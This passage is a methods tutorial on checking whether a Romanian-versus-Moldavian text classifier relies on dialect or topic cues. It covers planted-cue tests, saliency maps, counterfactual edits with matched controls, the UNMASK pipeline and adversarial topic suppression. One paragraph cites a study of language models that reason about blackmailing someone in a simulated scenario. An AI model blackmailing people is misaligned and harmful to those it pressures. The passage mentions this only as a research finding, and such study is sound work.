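A researcher could run a planted-cue test using only MOROCO's Romanian articles, so that differences between the countries can't affect the results. The researcher would first divide politics and sports articles at random into two groups, A and B. A network trained to separate the groups should score 50% on new articles. The researcher would then create three versions of the data.

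- **Spelling only:** In group B, a script changes *când* to *cînd*, *până* to *pînă* and so on. The groups otherwise stay the same.
- **Topic only:** The spelling stays the same, but group A receives 80% of the politics articles and 20% of the sports articles, and group B receives the rest.
- **Both:** The articles are divided as in the second version and the spelling changed as in the first.

In the second version, a network that recognises the topic perfectly will score 80%. If some websites specialise in sports, their house style would also become a clue. Making the punctuation uniform would reduce this risk.

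The researcher should next confirm what each network learned. Changing an article's spelling should change the spelling network's answer in at least 85% of cases and the topic network's in fewer than 10%. These thresholds come from Adebayo and colleagues. The topic network should assign nearly all new politics articles to A, whichever group they came from. Further versions could make the spelling less reliable, for example by using it in 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

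For the spelling network, the test is whether the map's highest value falls on a window that contains a changed letter. The researcher should compare how often this happens with chance, because a random 51-character window in a 159-character sentence contains any given letter about 32% of the time. The researcher should also compute maps for the topic network on texts with the changed spelling. That network never learned to use *cînd*, so strong shading on the word would be a false alarm. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses the same idea, adding the word "peach" to 95% of the sentences in one class only after training.

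The last part tests how well people read the maps. Coders would name the cue in each map from a mixed set produced by the three networks, knowing only that each network separates two groups of texts. All the articles come from Romanian sites, so any dialect cue they named in a map from the topic network would be a mistake. Găman and Ionescu found dialect cues in 17 of their 20 maps. If coders found them almost as often in maps from the topic network, which had learned only to tell politics from sports, that count would be no evidence that the original network relied on dialect.

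## Confirming a highlighted cue by editing the text

A coder reading a saliency map can only propose which cue the network used. Găman and Ionescu report that in M4, one of the published Moldavian sentences, the network focuses on *cei mai mulți bani* ("the most money"). They consider the phrase's position at the start of the sentence the dialect cue, because a Romanian would put it after the verb. But the sentence also contains *mîncare* ("food") in its Moldovan spelling, and the network may have relied on that instead. To test this, a researcher can move the phrase after the verb in one copy of the sentence and give *mîncare* its Romanian spelling in another. If only the respelling lowers the predicted probability of Moldavian, the network relied on the spelling.

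A counterfactual edit removes or swaps one cue and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It tests that specific cue, whether a saliency map or a linguist suggested it, while a deletion test checks whether a map ranks stretches of text correctly.

### From highlights to a list of cues

The researcher first computes maps for the whole test set and averages each word's map value over all its occurrences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this with the attention scores of sentiment classifiers. Words that occurred only a few times sometimes got very high averages by accident, so they subtracted a penalty:

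adjusted score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the number of occurrences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 1.44 and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.14.

Xie and colleagues removed wrong predictions and words shared by both dialects, which makes sense for compiling a dialect dictionary. When testing whether a classifier relies on dialect or topic, the researcher should keep these predictions and words, because errors may reveal topic shortcuts and shared words like *companie* can still be cues.

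The next step is to group the words into candidate cues. *Cînd*, *pînă* and *mîna* belong to one spelling cue, and *compania* and *companii* to one word preference. Counting each cue by country and topic then shows which cues are common enough to test and which depend on a single topic.

Wang and colleagues also compared each word's importance across datasets. "Spielberg" may matter to a classifier of film reviews but not to one of restaurant reviews, which suggests a shortcut. For Romanian, one could compare politics with sports, and *cînd* should matter in both. Comparing datasets can wrongly flag legitimate words that occur in only one domain, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, so Wang and colleagues then replaced words with synonyms. In one kitchen product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. They treated this as a sign of a shortcut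 because the meaning had hardly changed.

Swapping *întreprindere* for *companie* keeps the subject and changes only which dialect's preferred word appears, so a shift in the prediction is evidence that the classifier relies on a dialect cue.

### Why every edit needs a control

A model's output can change after any edit, even an irrelevant one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 919 medical exam questions. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Without the second figure, the first would look like gender bias.

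Every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. One remedy is to compare the edit with a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share of the text. When an earlier medical study was reanalysed this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in models that guess people's occupations from their biographies.

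For a character-level network, a control edit should match the tested edit in the number of characters changed, their rough position in the text, and the change in length. Length must match because changing it moves later letters into different pooling groups. A control for changing *î* to *â* could replace *dar* ("but") with *iar* ("while"), which changes one letter and leaves a correct word. Changing a random letter would be a poor control because it creates a misspelling. The researcher should also check that *dar* and *iar* are each about equally common in the two countries.

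Controls also correct for a ceiling effect. If the classifier gives a sentence a 97% probability of being Moldavian, that probability can rise by at most three points, so almost any edit will lower it on average.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used several controls to test whether language models associate African American English with negative stereotypes. These included standard American English with random changes to characters and words, and texts in other dialects. Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes to some extent, but Indian English did not. The study also compared *finna* with *fixin to*, a Southern variant. A similar control for Romanian would insert a regional word from Transylvania. If that word raised the Moldavian score as much as *cînd* does, the network would be reacting to anything unusual.

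Yang and colleagues recommend measuring changes in probability instead of counting changed labels. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real effect, but it doesn't change the predicted label. In their experiments, measures based on each text's probabilities were much better at detecting effects.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 Moldavian sentences at random and finds a word-internal *î* in 200 of them. Replacing the *î* with *â* lowers the classifier's probability for Moldavian by 0.20 on average, and control edits lower it by 0.03, so the spelling accounts for about 0.17 of the drop. The table also includes a synonym pair and a subject word. All the figures are invented.

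| Edit | Sentences with the cue | Drop after edit | Drop after control | Net drop | Net drop averaged over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *î* → *â* | 200 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
| *întreprindere* → *companie* | 50 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| *leul moldovenesc* → *francul elvețian* | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0075 |

The last edit replaces the Moldovan leu with the Swiss franc, a currency that newspapers in either country might mention. The two phrases have the same number of characters.

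A paired t-test shows whether a net drop could be due to chance. For each sentence, the researcher subtracts the drop after the control from the drop after the edit. If *d* is the average of these differences, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of sentences, then

*t* = *d* / (*s*/√*n*)

With *s* = 0.30, the spelling edit gives *t* ≈ 8 and a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.21. The interval for the synonym pair is about −0.03 to 0.13, so the test does not establish whether the network uses the word at all. Detecting a net drop of 0.05 with 80% probability would require about 280 sentences.

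The leu has the largest effect where it occurs, but the spelling matters more overall because it is more common. The researcher should also make the opposite edit, giving Romanian sentences the *î* spelling, and report that result separately, because adding a cue can have a larger or smaller effect than removing it, depending on what else is in the sentence.

### Comparing dialect and topic as a whole

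If a sentence contains *cînd* and also mentions the leu, either cue may be enough to keep the prediction Moldavian when the other is removed, so adding up the last column would not give the network's total reliance on each kind of cue. The researcher should also replace all known dialect cues together, all known topic cues together, and then both groups. The next table shows invented average probabilities of Moldavian, corrected for control edits.

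| | Topic cues kept | Topic cues replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialect cues kept** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Dialect cues replaced** | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Replacing only the dialect cues lowers the probability by 0.06, and replacing only the topic cues lowers it by 0.10. Replacing both lowers it by 0.35, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, so testing one group of cues at a time would badly underestimate how much the classifier relies on each.

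One fair way to divide the 0.35 between dialect and topic is to average each group's effect with the other group present and with it absent. Dialect gets (0.06 + 0.25)/2 = 0.155 and topic gets (0.10 + 0.29)/2 = 0.195, so this network would rely somewhat more on topic. SHAP uses the same kind of averaging.

The comparison covers only the cues on the researcher's lists. A network with no usable evidence should average about 0.50, so a final value of 0.55 means the lists cover most of what it uses. If the average had stayed at 0.80, much of its evidence would come from other cues, perhaps house style or many weak topic words.

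### UNMASK: from correlation to use

Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of this procedure in UNMASK. BERT used nine of UNMASK's ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The language model GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, each as a line of code. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code for errors, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. The researchers then removed invalid patterns and duplicates, which left 172.

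Checking each pattern for an association with a label meant hundreds of tests, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. They then repeated the significant tests on the 30% of examples they had set aside. They kept the ten best patterns that did not largely duplicate one another.

The next check uses only unedited examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and measures how often the classifier still chooses the label associated with the pattern. For Romanian, these would be sentences containing *cînd* from Romanian sites. If the network often labels them Moldavian, it probably relies on the spelling. All ten patterns passed this check.

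Finally, GPT-4o edited each pattern out of a set of examples while trying to keep the correct label unchanged. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled each edited example without being given the expected label. The researchers counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern and its label are associated in the data, with 1 meaning no association.

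| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, BERT | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
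| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same data. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a model uses it. Even if *demarat* is far more common in Romania than in Moldova, one network might rely on it while another ignores it. Word counts are the same for both networks, so to tell them apart, a researcher can edit the word and check whether each network's prediction changes.

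The last row does not settle whether the models use this pattern. The researchers obtained only 27 usable pairs for it, and BERT's average drop was about as large as for some confirmed patterns. They calculated that a test of this size would detect such an effect only 34% of the time.

When BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative, UNMASK confirmed none of the five patterns common enough to test on one dataset and none of the eight on another, and the average changes were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because words such as "terrible" are the real signal in this task. The edited review also had to remain negative, so it still contained other negative wording. In a dialect test, the editor should not compensate in this way. If it removes *cînd* but adds another Moldovan word to keep the text Moldavian, the test will miss the network's reliance on the spelling.

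The method has two weaknesses as a measure of individual cues. When several patterns occurred in one example, the editor removed them together, so the drop is an upper limit on what each contributed. A test on toxic comments found that BERT used all ten patterns when they were removed together, but only nine when they were removed one at a time. The t-test compares edited texts with the originals, not with control edits, so some of the drop may reflect general sensitivity to changes.

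### When an edit misleads

Automatic replacement can create text that nobody would write. A script that changes every *î* inside a word to *â* turns *sînt* into *sânt* instead of *sunt*, and it misspells exceptions such as *neînsoțiți*. A list of word pairs avoids these errors. The script should also change every affected word in a text, because *când* next to *pînă* mixes two norms. Some word swaps also require changes to adjective endings, as when swapping the feminine *formațiune* and the non-feminine *partid*, and the control edit must then be larger to match.

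Evidence from a different setting suggests that unnatural edits can hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models that reason in writing before deciding whether to blackmail someone in a simulated scenario. Inserting handwritten sentences into the reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate, but replacing sentences with ones the model had generated lowered it by up to 100%. A text classifier cannot detect and correct for an odd sentence as these models did, but it may still respond unpredictably to text unlike its training data.

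Words that reflect both dialect and topic need two edits. Replacing *tenismen* with *jucător de tenis* removes the Moldovan word but keeps the topic of tennis. Replacing it with *fotbalist* ("footballer") removes both. If the net drops are 0.08 and 0.12, the word preference accounts for about 0.08 and tennis for the other 0.04. This method doesn't work for words such as *întreprindere* in the legal term *întreprindere de stat*, because replacing the word also changes what the sentence reports.

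Some edits, such as changing the word order in M4, are hard to script. A language model can make them faster than a person, but it may change more than the researcher asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found this in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score the quality of a text. They added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether reviews started with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review with added errors scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, apparently because the errors were gone.

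They solve this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites. When GPT-4o rewrote the same review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which correctly implied that the first letter had no effect. As the researchers added more errors, the single rewrite became more misleading, but the double rewrite still gave an effect near zero over the whole set.

For Romanian, the researcher would ask for a version in Romanian usage, have that version rewritten in Moldovan usage, and compare the two. Both would contain the same incidental corrections, such as restored accents. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if these side effects simply add to the score and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Here they could easily depend on the direction. An editor asked to change only the word order towards Moldovan usage might also write *î*, and one asked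 for the reverse might write *â*. The spelling would then count as part of the effect of word order. A program that rejects any edit affecting other words or letters would prevent this.

### After confirming a topic shortcut

If the edits show that a network relies heavily on topic, the researcher can mask the words responsible and retrain, but the network may then rely on other words about the same subject. A more general approach is to train the network to discard information about topic.

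In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) tried this on classifiers that identify a writer's native language from English texts. Swedes often write about Sweden, so an ordinary classifier learns to rely on the country's name. The researchers scored how over-represented each word was in the texts of each language's speakers. The top words for Romanian speakers included "romania", "moldova" and "bucharest". They used these scores to compute a topic profile for every text.

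Their network turns each text *x* into a numerical summary *h*(*x*). One part, *c*, predicts the native language from this summary, and another part, the adversary *a*, tries to recover the topic profile. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, only the adversary learns. In the second, the adversary stays fixed and the rest of the network learns to minimise

CE(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) + CE(*a*(*h*(*x*)), *U*)

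CE is cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error), *y* is the correct language, and *U* gives every topic the same probability. The second term is smallest when the adversary can't distinguish the topics.

At first, the network encoded the topics in a different way, and the adversary soon learned to recover them. The researchers therefore trained a new adversary in each round, kept the old ones, and used one at random at every step, because hiding the topics from all of them is much harder.

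The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary and new networks. The essays come from an English test with eight set questions, and "new" means a question absent from training. The Reddit posts come from forums about Europe, and "new" means other forums.

| | Essays, familiar | Essays, new | Reddit, familiar | Reddit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Topic-suppressing network | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

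The method worked well on the essays, raising accuracy on new questions by about two points with almost no downside. On Reddit, accuracy fell in both columns. The new network did rely less on topic there. Masking the 20 most typical words for each language in the familiar forums lowered its accuracy by 10 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary network. But country names also help on other forums, so the new network relied less on a cue that still worked. With those words masked, the two networks were nearly equal on the new forums, at 21.6% and 21.0%. Saliency maps still highlighted "greece", "romania" and "france", so the suppression was incomplete.

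If applied to MOROCO unchanged, this method would teach the network to discard dialect along with topic, because the words most over-represented in the Moldovan articles include the dialect cues *cînd* and *pînă*. The topic profile should use only words that the edits have confirmed as topic cues.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested other remedies that use the confirmed patterns. One retrains only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern, for every label. This raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% on toxic comments. It didn't help on language inference, where a different method worked best. That method combines the classifier with a small model given only the shortcut patterns, so that the classifier is less likely to learn them, and it also reweights the training examples. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test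 where shared words are misleading.

For the Romanian network, balanced retraining would need Romanian articles that mention the Moldovan leu and Moldovan articles that don't. Such Romanian articles may be scarce, so the researcher might have to collect more. The edited texts should stay out of the training data so that they can be used to test the retrained network. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their edits on BERT after three versions of balanced retraining, the average effect of the shortcuts had fallen by 60% to 62%.
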